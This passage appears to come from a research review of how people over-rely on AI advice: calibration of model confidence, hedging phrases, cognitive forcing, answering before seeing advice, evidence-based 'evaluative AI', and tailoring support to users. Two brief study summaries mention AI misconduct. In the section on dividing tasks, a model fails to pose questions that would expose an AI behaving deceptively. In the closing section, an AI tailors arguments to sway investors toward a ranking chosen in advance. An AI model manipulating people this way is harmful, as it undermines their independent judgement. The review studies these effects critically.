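This gain is easy to lose. If the software wrongly showed 85% for the second group, a doctor who knew that she was right 70% of the time would follow the AI on those scans too and get 80 right. She would also get 80 right if the figures were accurate but she ignored them and always followed the AI. The figures also make no difference if the doctor struggles with the same scans as the AI. If she were right on only 30 of the second group, she would do best to follow the AI on every scan, whatever figures the software showed.

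Language models often contain some usable information about their own reliability. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probability a model assigns to each option, and these probabilities track accuracy reasonably well. But users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches users.

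In experiments with models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, 301 people read models' answers and explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The calibration gap is the mismatch between the reader's confidence and the model's. In the study's illustration, a model gives its answer a 46% probability of being right, and a reader persuaded by the explanation gives it 95%. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model's probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones and how well readers' estimates do.

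People who read the models' default explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. The models also wrote explanations that began by expressing low, medium or high confidence. Both gaps shrank when this wording matched the model's internal probability.

The size of the overestimate partly reflects the questions. The team deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the models were right on only 50–63% of them. As with the film questions, people who are used to chatbots being right would guess too high. But the finding about length is hard to explain this way, because people's experience with chatbots gives them no obvious reason to believe a longer version of the same answer. The participants also mainly estimated probabilities, and a better estimate doesn't always lead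 to a better decision.

Words convey probability only roughly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases.

| Phrase | Relied on |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

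People treated the phrase "not 100% sure" almost as a refusal to answer, even though a model that isn't 100% sure could still be 95% sure. Responses to nearly identical phrases, such as "pretty sure" and "pretty certain", differed by 28 points. These figures are rough, because they all fall in steps of four points, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. But if people react to real advice this way, a model that hedges on answers that are right 70% of the time will cause under-reliance, and one that never hedges will cause over-reliance.

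A hedge can still help when the answer is likely to be wrong. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested health answers that began with that phrase. Warren and colleagues cite the result as evidence that such wording reduces over-reliance. Participants in Kim's experiment opened the links only about 7% of the time, so a hedge in the text may reach people who would never check a source.

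People can misread numbers too, although numbers avoid the ambiguity of words. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI judged the windmill claim false with "31% certainty". A reader who took that as a probability would conclude that the claim was more likely true than false, the opposite of the AI's verdict. The figure actually came from a measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible verdicts. Such a score can be low even when the model strongly favours one answer. On one common scale, where zero means an even split and 100% means no doubt, a model that puts 81% on "false" and 19% on "true" scores only 30%.

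The certainty figures in that experiment also did not indicate which verdicts were right, because the researchers had balanced the claims so that the AI was wrong equally often at high and low certainty. Participants couldn't know this, and they used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts but only 46.5% of the low-certainty ones, a significant difference. People therefore do act on a stated certainty figure, in this case without any evidence that it was accurate.

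## Changing when and how the advice appears

Users can accept a recommendation without reading the explanations, sources and confidence figures that usually accompany it. Some designers therefore change the order, amount or form of the help. Many of their designs use cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt doctors who might otherwise settle on the first diagnosis they think of.

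A doctor reading a scan would meet the main designs like this.

| Design | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Answer first | The scan alone. The AI's answer appears after she enters a diagnosis, and she can then change hers. |
| Wait | The scan, with a message that the AI is working. Its answer appears after 30 seconds. |
| On request | The scan, with a button that reveals the AI's answer. |
| Partial explanation | The AI's answer, with only part of the explanation. |
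| Explanation only | The reasons, without the answer they support. |
| Evidence for each option | The findings for and against each possible diagnosis, without a recommendation. |

### Waiting, asking and answering first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested making people wait for an AI's advice, ask for it, or answer before seeing it. The 199 participants, all crowd workers, looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, with about ten options for each choice. A simulated AI found the main source of carbohydrate in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one. For comparison, some participants had no AI, and others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The results for choosing which ingredient to remove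 were as follows.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Wait, ask or answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced over-reliance, but on the meals the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. On the full task of removing and replacing an ingredient, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is weak evidence that answering first in particular helps, although later studies cite it for that.

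Participants rated the forced designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. They also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less willing to use them often, but neither difference was statistically significant. The correlations were clearer evidence of a trade-off, because the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its interface by customer ratings might therefore pick one that lets more errors through.

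The benefit also seemed to depend on need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. On the meals the AI got wrong, cognitive forcing raised accuracy on the complete task from 2% to 11% among people with high scores. Among people with low scores, accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant increase. But both groups improved by similar amounts at the easier task of choosing the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% for high scorers and from 9% to 26% for low scorers.

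Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing may have worked by making the task itself harder, which in their account makes checking an explanation more worthwhile. The ratings give this little support, because people found the forced designs more complex but did not find the task more difficult.

A forcing step can also be a question. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people looked for errors in an AI's plan and draft for a piece of writing. Those given "what if" prompts missed more errors than those given prompts about the plan's assumptions, and no other difference in over-reliance was significant. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had an AI ask 18 people questions about its advice on meals for diabetes. The questions did not significantly improve accuracy, but the sample was too small to rule out an improvement.

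### Why catching more errors may not improve decisions

When the doctor in the 100-scan example disagrees with the AI, she accepts its right answer on 18 of 22 scans and rejects its wrong answer on 3 of 12, and she gets 79 scans right overall. Suppose a forcing step makes her stick to her own answers more often, so that she rejects wrong advice on 6 scans but accepts right advice on only 15. Her over-reliance rate falls from 75% to 50%, but she still gets 79 scans right.

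She could easily do worse. The AI is right in most of their disagreements, so a step that makes her keep her own answer more often, regardless of whether the AI is right, lowers her score. If she kept it 10 percentage points more often in both cases, she would avoid 1.2 errors on average but make 2.2 new ones.

Something similar probably happened with the meals. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so the averages in the table imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the other three quarters from about 72% to about 67%. People gained almost 5 points overall by catching the AI's errors and lost almost 4 by missing its good advice. These figures are rough because Buçinca and colleagues adjusted their averages statistically. Forcing could still be worthwhile if following wrong advice did much more harm than rejecting right advice.

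### Does answering first protect people?

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) compared showing people the AI's advice before and after they made their own judgement. They modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalonia to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending. Officials see its rating first and then confirm or change it, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

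In the first experiment, 150 people from Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. All the statements about a defendant pointed the same way. A fictitious AI's rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group made their own judgement and then confirmed or modified the AI's rating, while the other group did these steps in reverse order.

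In the third case, where the AI's rating was wrong, 66.2% of the people who answered before seeing it judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first. The advantage shrank once the people who had answered first also saw the rating. When both groups confirmed or modified it, 43.2% of those who had answered first were right, compared with 34.2% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

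Of the 74 people who answered first, 49 had the right answer before they saw the AI's rating and 32 had it afterwards, but only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI. The remaining 32 people must have chosen "medium", the only other option. At least some of them had moved partway towards the AI, like the pathologist who wrote 27%, so counting only full agreement would miss them.

The second experiment had 260 Spanish speakers, nine cases and clearer statements, and the AI was wrong in three of the cases. Again, participants who answered before seeing the AI's rating made better judgements. But when the wrong rating was on the screen, 31.3% of those who had answered first were right in all three cases, compared with 29.5% of the others.

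A later experiment found that answering before seeing the advice increased over-reliance. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, recruited 300 people to imagine working in a university's student support office. They read 15 students' grades and family backgrounds and predicted who would drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong about four of them. People who answered first were significantly more likely to accept wrong advice, with odds about 1.6 times as high. The paper's abstract understates this result, reporting no evidence that answering first reduces over-reliance.

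| | Buçinca | Agudo, first experiment | Agudo, second experiment | Spillner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 199 in the US | 150 from Spain | 260 Spanish speakers | 300, mostly in Europe and Africa |
| Task | Find the main carbohydrate | Judge guilt | Judge guilt | Predict dropout |
| Wrong advice | 3 of 12 meals per design | 1 of 3 cases | 3 of 9 cases | 4 of 15 students |
| Measure of over-reliance | Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | Ended on the AI's wrong rating | Did so at least once | Agreed with a wrong prediction |
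| Effect of answering first | Lower, pooled with waiting and asking | No clear difference | No clear difference | Higher |

Differences between the tasks may explain part of the conflict. Someone who has already spotted the rice on a plate can see that the AI's answer leaves it out. A student's record is harder to judge with certainty. Participants who predicted dropout on their own were right 67% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI, so they had some reason to defer to it when it disagreed.

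That can't explain Agudo's results, since the witness statements were clear. The interface may have mattered, because Buçinca's participants revised their own answer, whereas Agudo's had to confirm or modify the AI's rating, which made that rating the starting point again. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Neither difference explains why over-reliance rose in Spillner's experiment. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's view of it. The finding also rests on only four wrong predictions, which were the same for every participant, and different students might have produced a different result.

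Other evidence is just as mixed. In the experiment by Chen, Luo and Sra, participants all answered before seeing the advice, yet they still gave up 94 of 203 right answers after wrong advice. In the dermatology experiments, whether the answer or the advice came first made no detectable difference to final accuracy. Spillner and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues in which veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, but lower agreement alone doesn't show that they decided better.

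A person's first answer may be more useful to someone else than to that person. Agudo and colleagues propose that people decide first, the AI then gives a second opinion, and an auditor or committee settles any disagreement. This would preserve people's unaided judgements, which are more accurate when the AI is wrong. But it would cost more, and the experiments did not test whether a committee would resist the AI's advice any better.

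### Withholding part of the explanation, or the answer

A partial explanation is meant to leave some of the reasoning to the user. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) describes two tests of this. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network with a distance marked on each link. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation.

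Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. The paper recommends partial explanations for fields such as medical diagnosis, but its results better support full ones in tasks like these. A person can check a path by adding up the distances, much as participants in the maze experiments could follow a line to the exit. Withholding part of the explanation may therefore only make checking harder. People with a high need for cognition benefited more from the explanations.

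*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) removed the recommendation and kept the explanation. The study tested whether people learn from an AI's help, since people seldom learn from information they haven't thought about. Participants chose which of two meals had more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Three questions spread through the quiz depended on the same fact, such as that avocados are high in fat. Participants answered the first without help, the second with help from a simulated AI and the third without help.

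Each score below is the share of the possible improvement that people achieved. A score of 0.34 means they closed about a third of the gap between their first result and a perfect one. The last column gives the same people's learning score for facts where they had no AI and were told only whether their answers were right.

| Experiment | Help from the AI | Improvement with help | Learning | Learning without AI |
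|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (251 people) | Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 2 (268 people) | Answer first, then both | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 3 (221 people) | Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three designs improved answers while the help was available, but people learned significantly more than without AI only when they had to work out the answer from the explanation. A repeat of the third experiment with new participants gave the same result. People with a high need for cognition learned more from this design (0.39) than people with a low need (0.26). Users who learn from a tool might be better able to work without it, which is relevant to Bainbridge's concern about loss of practice.

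The result has narrow support, though. The AI was always right, so the experiments can't show whether people would catch a false explanation. The explanations also nearly gave away the answer. Anyone who reads that avocados are high in fat, and sees avocado in only one of the two meals, has little left to work out. A doctor given a list of findings on a scan would have far more to do. Gajos and Mamykina measured learning within a single short session, so they don't know how long it lasts.

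### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) wants to replace recommendations in some decisions. He imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are considering, then gives you the evidence for and against it and any alternative you raise. Miller argues that current decision support resembles Bluster and gives little further help to a user who disagrees with its recommendation.

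Miller's case draws on research by Gary Klein and others into how experts decide. Experts use intuition to narrow a problem to a few likely options, then look for evidence about each. A recommendation interrupts this by drawing attention to one option, and its explanation also requires the user to judge whether the software's reasoning is sound. A doctor diagnosing a patient, for example, must also work out why the AI produced its output. Miller calls his alternative evaluative AI and intends it for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to consider and must answer for. It would not suit a recruiter who has to review two hundred files in an afternoon.

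Such a tool needs a way to score evidence for every option. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the finding if the option is true ÷ probability of the finding if it is false)

Suppose that 60% of expensive houses are very well built, compared with 15% of other houses. Good construction then has a weight of log 4, or about 1.4, in favour of a high price. If 10% of expensive houses lack air conditioning and 20% of others do, its absence has a weight of log 0.5, or about −0.7. A well-built house without air conditioning has a total of about 0.7, so the evidence favours a high price. Adding the weights assumes that the features are independent.

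Le and colleagues asked lay people to judge whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The first group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about it. The second saw the same evidence without the prediction, and the third saw the evidence about all three price levels without a prediction. The third group judged prices more accurately than the first and over-relied less, but it under-relied slightly more. It also under-relied less than the second group.

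This is encouraging, but the design doesn't remove the recommendation entirely. The training data contained equal numbers of cheap, medium and expensive houses, so the AI's hidden prediction was the price level with the highest total weight, and participants could recover it by adding up the weights. Miller's approach also can't correct a model that has learned the wrong weights. Participants who saw all the evidence relied on it more and on their own background knowledge less, which could be a disadvantage if the evidence was misleading.

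A newer test, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), found no significant difference in accuracy between people with no AI, people with recommendations and people who could only explore the evidence. The 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. GPT-4's advice, produced in advance, was right 70% of the time. Decisions took an average of 48.5 seconds with the evidence alone and 28.9 seconds with a recommendation alone.

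Benk and Miller argue that equal accuracy hid a difference in how much evidence people required. They measured this with the criterion from signal detection theory:

*c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of real themes a person recognises, and *F* is the share of false ones they accept. *Z* converts each share into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. A higher *c* means someone needs more evidence before saying a theme is present. Recommendations lowered *c* by 0.19, or by 0.34 when they came with an explanation. Evidence alone lowered it by 0.09, which could be due to chance.

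Benk and Miller treat the lower threshold as a bias that could lead to false accusations in a criminal investigation. But people without AI started from a very cautious threshold of about 1.16, the score of someone who recognised half of the real themes and accepted 1% of the false ones. Recommendations moved people closer to zero, where they would miss real themes and accept false ones equally often. Whether that is harmful depends on which error is worse, and a hospital screening for cancer might want a lower threshold. Miller helped to run both tests of his own proposal, so independent tests would be valuable.

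*AI help me think but for myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a related design in which participants wrote down their reasons for an investment decision and the AI built on them. This fitted people's own thinking better than an AI that gave recommendations, and it led to slightly better outcomes. The recommendations took less mental effort to use. They also offered more new ideas, possibly because an AI that starts from the user's reasoning can leave out what the user overlooked.

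*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) presents a writing program that shows people how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestion. The program seemed to make users more aware of what they had borrowed, but only four people tried it.

### Showing two answers or dividing the task

A tool can also show more than one answer, or ask a person for help with only part of a problem. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested both approaches with GPT-5-mini and lay participants. The questions covered science, factual research, long documents and detecting deceptive behaviour. People received help only on the questions where the model was least confident, and the results include 122 of those questions.

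In the first design, participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, so participants with help beat it by less than one question.

| Model's own answer | Change in people's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right | +17.4 points |
| Wrong | +5.3 points (not significant) |

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues see this as evidence of over-reliance, because people benefited mainly when the model was right. Participants also favoured the first suggestion even when the second was correct. But wrong advice made people less accurate in most of the experiments described so far, whereas the estimate here is a small gain in accuracy. The second suggestion might have helped people avoid the model's mistakes, but the study did not test this by comparing two suggestions with one.

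In the second design, the model divided each question into about nine smaller ones and gave participants the ones where its confidence was low, about a fifth of the total. It then combined its own answers with theirs into a final answer. Compared with when people worked alone, accuracy was 25 points higher on questions about long documents and 10 points higher on factual research. It was no higher on deception questions, and it was 41.7 points lower on a set of difficult science questions. These figures are rough because the 122 questions were spread across eight collections.

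The largest of these gains is weak evidence about human judgement, because on the long documents the model passed only 0.5% of the smaller questions to people and did nearly all the work itself. On deception, the model often produced the wrong questions. For a conversation about gardening, for example, it produced questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so a person who saw only those questions had no chance to notice the deception.

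## Which differences between users matter

People in these experiments differed greatly, which the averages don't show. Cognitive forcing seemed to help people more if they enjoyed effortful thinking, and expertise seemed to affect how people used explanations of skin diagnoses. A designer might therefore want to give different users different support. That would require a practical way to learn something about each user that predicts which support will work best. The main candidates are the user's personality, their skill at the task and how they have used the tool so far.

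Tailoring is useful when the best support for one group of users is not the best for another, or when the support takes up some users' time without helping them. A difference in how much users over-rely is not enough to justify it. Suppose cautious users follow 20% of wrong recommendations and trusting users follow 40%, and asking users to answer before they see the AI's recommendation lowers both rates by 10 percentage points. Everyone should get that step, even though the groups differ.

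### Personality

Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, adapted a tutoring program to students' need for cognition and conscientiousness, which covers dedication to goals and managing tasks well. The program teaches an algorithm for problems like sudoku, in which every choice has to satisfy a set of rules. It gives students hints based on how they work, and a button under each hint opens as many as six pages explaining why and how the program chose it.

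In an earlier study by Conati's group, students low in conscientiousness learned more when hints came with explanations, while highly conscientious students learned less. Students low in need for cognition tended to ignore the explanations. For students low in both traits, the team therefore made the first page of the explanation open automatically beside the hint, and added a message urging them to keep reading if they tried to close the explanation within 27 seconds.

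The team recruited 39 students with low scores on both traits and gave them either the original program or the changed one. Three students never received a hint, so the team left them out of the analysis.

| | Original program | Changed program |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 16 | 20 |
| Went beyond the first page of an explanation | 3 | 14 |
| Average time looking at explanations, per hint | 6.6 seconds | 34.1 seconds |
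| Share of the possible improvement in test scores | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Opening the page automatically probably made most of the difference, since 7 of the 10 students who saw the message dismissed it. The gain in learning was almost three times the typical spread between students, and an effect that large in such a small sample needs to be replicated. Bahel and colleagues also report that students who looked at the explanations for longer learned more, but they calculated this correlation across both groups. The changed program raised both reading time and learning, so the two would be correlated even if reading had no effect.

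The experiment can't show that personality mattered, because every student had the same profile. Opening the page automatically might have helped everyone. The earlier study gives some reason to doubt this for highly conscientious students, but it tested explanations that students opened themselves. Neither result shows whether students would reject a bad hint.

Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, looked for differences between users that tailoring could use and found few. They asked 149 people to spend 20 minutes reviewing internet comments that an AI had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The screen showed the ten words that most influenced each label, and participants could correct the label or the words' weights. Afterwards, participants took a test, scored out of 15, of how well they understood the system.

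The researchers compared these results with each person's age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits. Only age and openness, a trait that covers curiosity and interest in new ideas, were related to actual understanding. Someone 30 years older scored a little under 2 points lower on average, and each extra point on the seven-point openness scale went with a score about half a point lower. Age and the five traits together explained about 11% of the variation in scores. How well people thought they understood the system was almost uncorrelated with their test scores (0.01), so a designer couldn't rely on asking users how well they understood it.

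Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and they also question fine-grained personalization for practical reasons. Researchers may study age, gender and personality because these are easy to collect. To get personalized explanations, users would have to fill in a questionnaire, which is worthwhile only for a tool they use repeatedly. A designer who knows that older users understand less still doesn't know which explanation they would understand better. Nimmo and colleagues would first address the larger differences between groups such as data scientists, domain experts and regulators.

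A study of 149 people has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.23, at which a trait would account for about 5% of the variation in scores. Strong links between these traits and understanding are therefore unlikely on this task, but the study could easily have missed weaker ones. Nearly all participants had little experience with AI, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of experience. Even the result for openness is doubtful, because the short questionnaire measures that trait poorly. The researchers didn't measure need for cognition or how often people accepted wrong labels. In addition, most people can recognise an insult without help from an AI.

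More importantly, everyone saw the same kind of explanation. The study could show whether some people understood it better than others, but not whether those people would have done better with a different one.

In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) examined that second question. They combined data from 146 people who judged loan applications and 96 who screened job applicants. Some participants saw how much each fact about an applicant contributed to the AI's prediction. Others saw rules or a summary meant to describe how the model behaves more generally. The table shows how often people followed the AI when it was wrong and had shown low confidence.

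| Need for cognition | Single prediction explained | General behaviour explained |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 11% | 28% |
| High | 24% | 17% |

Averaged over the two explanations, people with low and high need for cognition both followed wrong advice about 20% of the time. Those averages alone would not show that need for cognition predicted which explanation worked better. Cau and Spano suggest, but did not test, that concrete reasons helped the low group resist wrong advice, while people in the high group thought more about the reasons and persuaded themselves that the AI was right.

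The evidence is thin because it comes from only 133 decisions. The difference between the groups' responses was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.041), and the drop from 28% to 11% was not significant on its own (*p* = 0.10). The percentages also can't hold for both tasks. For the hiring task, the paper's regression implies that people with low scores followed 62% of wrong predictions with the first explanation and 81% with the second. For people with high scores, the figures are 80% and 67%. The pattern is the same, but over-reliance is several times as common as the earlier percentages suggest.

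Cau and Spano propose that software might withhold explanations of single predictions from people with a high need for cognition when the AI's confidence is low. But a low-confidence prediction can still be right. When the AI was right, people who saw these explanations had about 1.5 times the odds of answering correctly, so withholding them could also prevent some correct answers.

Other evidence about need for cognition is mixed. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) cites several studies in which people with a higher need for cognition over-relied less. But Cau and Spano's original loan experiment, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), found that the trait had no overall effect on accuracy, and the paper recommends looking beyond personality. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), need for cognition didn't predict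 how often people chose to use AI for a task, but their general attitude to AI did. Similarly, in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper, Lodde and colleagues studied 223 dermatologists and found that those who tended to trust technology more also relied more on the AI.

### Skill at the task

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tested whether skill predicts who benefits from AI. They analysed data from 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without AI. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect of AI ranged from a 1.3-point increase in a radiologist's average error to a 1.4-point reduction.

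Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Skill without AI didn't reliably predict it either when the researchers measured skill and benefit on different patients. When they used the same patients for both, the AI falsely appeared to help weaker radiologists significantly more. This happened because a radiologist who misreads a scan through bad luck looks less skilled, and the same misreading makes any later improvement look larger. Studies that report the greatest benefits for the weakest users may contain this error. The accuracy of the AI's predictions was a better guide to whether it would help, since wrong predictions made the radiologists perform worse.

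*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) did find larger gains among less able people. It used data from 667 people who answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The results differ from the radiologists', perhaps because a conversation gives people more ways to use an AI than a list of probabilities does.

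One analysis separately estimated each person's ability to work alone and with AI. The highest correlation between the two was 0.64, so unaided ability accounted for at most about 41% of the variation in ability with AI. A test of unaided skill would therefore miss much of what a designer needs to know. People whose messages showed more awareness of the information available to the AI got better results with it, but they were no better at solving problems alone.

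Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, in which the AI gave advice but couldn't converse. Participants differed in how readily they deferred to the AI, in some tasks almost as much as they differed in their own judgement. If someone always defers, how skilled they look will depend on how accurate the AI is. Accuracy with the tool is therefore a poor basis for deciding who needs more support, unless the designer looks separately at the cases where the advice was wrong.

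People's ratings of their own competence are a poor guide to how much help they need. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a 249-person experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which those who overestimated their competence tended to under-rely on the AI. A tool that gave confident users less help would therefore reduce it for some of the people who most needed it.

There is weak evidence that skill affects which explanation works best. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), more able participants accepted correct advice more often when its explanation included examples than when it listed only the importance of each feature. Less able participants showed no such improvement. But people who saw examples were more likely to give up their own correct answers for wrong advice, so the result isn't yet enough reason to show examples to more able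 users.

### What people do with the tool

A designer could skip these indirect clues and watch how someone responds to advice. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave people logic puzzles in which they used a set of rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers defined over-reliance as giving the same answer as the AI when that answer was not the best.

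In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without timers on the screen. The researchers split those who had AI help at the median level of over-reliance and called the upper half "overreliers". People's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted their half in the next ten. The published statistics imply that about 68% stayed in the same half, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Over-reliance was therefore fairly stable, but about a third of these people changed groups within one session.

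Personality predicted over-reliance less well. Swaroop and colleagues tested the Big Five personality traits, need for cognition and self-rated performance under pressure. None was a significant predictor, although need for cognition, neuroticism and self-rated performance under pressure came close to significance in some conditions. The paper reports these links as correlations of around 0.3, but correlations that strong would have been clearly significant with so many participants. The numbers are probably regression coefficients, which leaves the strength of the links unclear. The study measured each trait with only a few questions, so better questionnaires might predict over-reliance more accurately.

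Even a real correlation of 0.3 would not help much in sorting people. If both the trait and over-reliance follow a bell curve, splitting people at the trait's median would put only 60% in the correct half for over-reliance. Sorting them after ten minutes of observation was somewhat more accurate. Continued observation also lets a designer update the estimate as the person learns or the AI changes, whereas a questionnaire gives one answer at the start.

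In the first experiment, people worked in four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without timers. Their over-reliance in the first shift predicted their later behaviour only if that shift had timers. The group that started without timers had only 41 people, but its results suggest that observing someone in a calm training session may not show how they will behave in a busy clinic.

Measuring a user's over-reliance also requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and a good AI makes few mistakes to measure it on. If an AI is wrong on 4 of 40 cases, a user who normally follows half of its wrong recommendations has a 31% chance of following at most one of the four, and would then look careful. An organisation could get more evidence by mixing past cases with known outcomes into the user's work.

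The best support may depend on the case as well as the person. In *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, older people and people high in openness were less likely to change their answers after seeing advice. The likelihood fell by 0.36 percentage points per year of age, or about 14 points over 40 years. It also fell by 0.49 points for each point of confidence in the first answer, on a scale from 0 to 100, so someone who was 50% confident would be about 20 points more likely to switch than someone who was 90% confident. Unlike age, confidence can change from case to case, and software can ask users about it each time.

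Swaroop and colleagues showed some participants the AI's answer immediately on some puzzles and had them answer first on others. Under time pressure, the overreliers scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the AI's answer immediately and 70% when they answered first. The other participants did about equally well either way, and were faster when they saw the AI's answer immediately. If this holds up, a tool could have only overreliers answer first, without slowing down everyone else. But the result is exploratory and comes from one part of the sample, and the researchers used the same session to identify the overreliers and to measure the benefit.

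### Testing whether tailoring helps

A proper test would compare three ways of assigning explanations, which Cau and Spano's percentages can illustrate. Suppose half of a tool's users have a low need for cognition and half have a high one. The tool could show everyone the same explanation, show each group the one that worked better for it (matched), or show each group the other one (mismatched).

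| Policy | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|
| Single prediction explained to everyone | 17.5% |
| General behaviour explained to everyone | 22.5% |
| Matched | 14% |
| Mismatched | 26% |

Matched support beats mismatched support by 12 percentage points, but it beats the better uniform policy by only 3.5 points. Comparing only matched and mismatched support would greatly overstate the value of tailoring. This may also have happened in research on persuasion. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites a study in which people found political advertisements that matched their personality more persuasive than mismatched ones. It also cites other studies in which AI-written political messages tailored to people's profiles worked no better than untargeted ones.

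The small advantage over a uniform policy also disappears if the software often misjudges its users. Bahel and colleagues hope to detect traits automatically from people's clicks and eye movements. If such software sorted a share *q* of each group correctly and gave everyone else the mismatched explanation, the rate of over-reliance would be

14*q* + 26(1 − *q*) = 26 − 12*q*

This is below 17.5% only if *q* is more than 71%. Software less accurate than that would do more harm than showing everyone an explanation of the single prediction.

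These percentages also overstate the benefit of matched support, because they come from the same data that showed which explanation suited which group. Chance alone will usually make one explanation look better for each group. For a fair test, researchers would fix the matching rule in advance and apply it to new people. They would measure the relevant characteristic, then randomly assign each person to matched support, mismatched support or the best uniform design. Comparing matched support with the uniform design would show whether tailoring is better than giving everyone the same design, while comparing it with mismatched support would show whether the characteristic explains the benefit. For example, if students with a high need for cognition also learned more when explanations opened automatically, Bahel's program should open them automatically for everyone.

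Such a test has to measure the quality of decisions, because tailored advice can be more persuasive without being better. Rahman and colleagues asked 240 US investors to rank three similarly attractive stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. Matching its style to the investor's personality made no reliable difference. When the AI tailored its arguments to the investor's circumstances and values, the share who changed their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%, though they didn't rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy. There was no correct ranking, so these changes weren't improvements, and the same technique could make people follow wrong advice more often.

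The test would also need many participants, because detecting a difference in an explanation's effect between two equal-sized groups of users requires about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

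## Systems that adapt their help to each user

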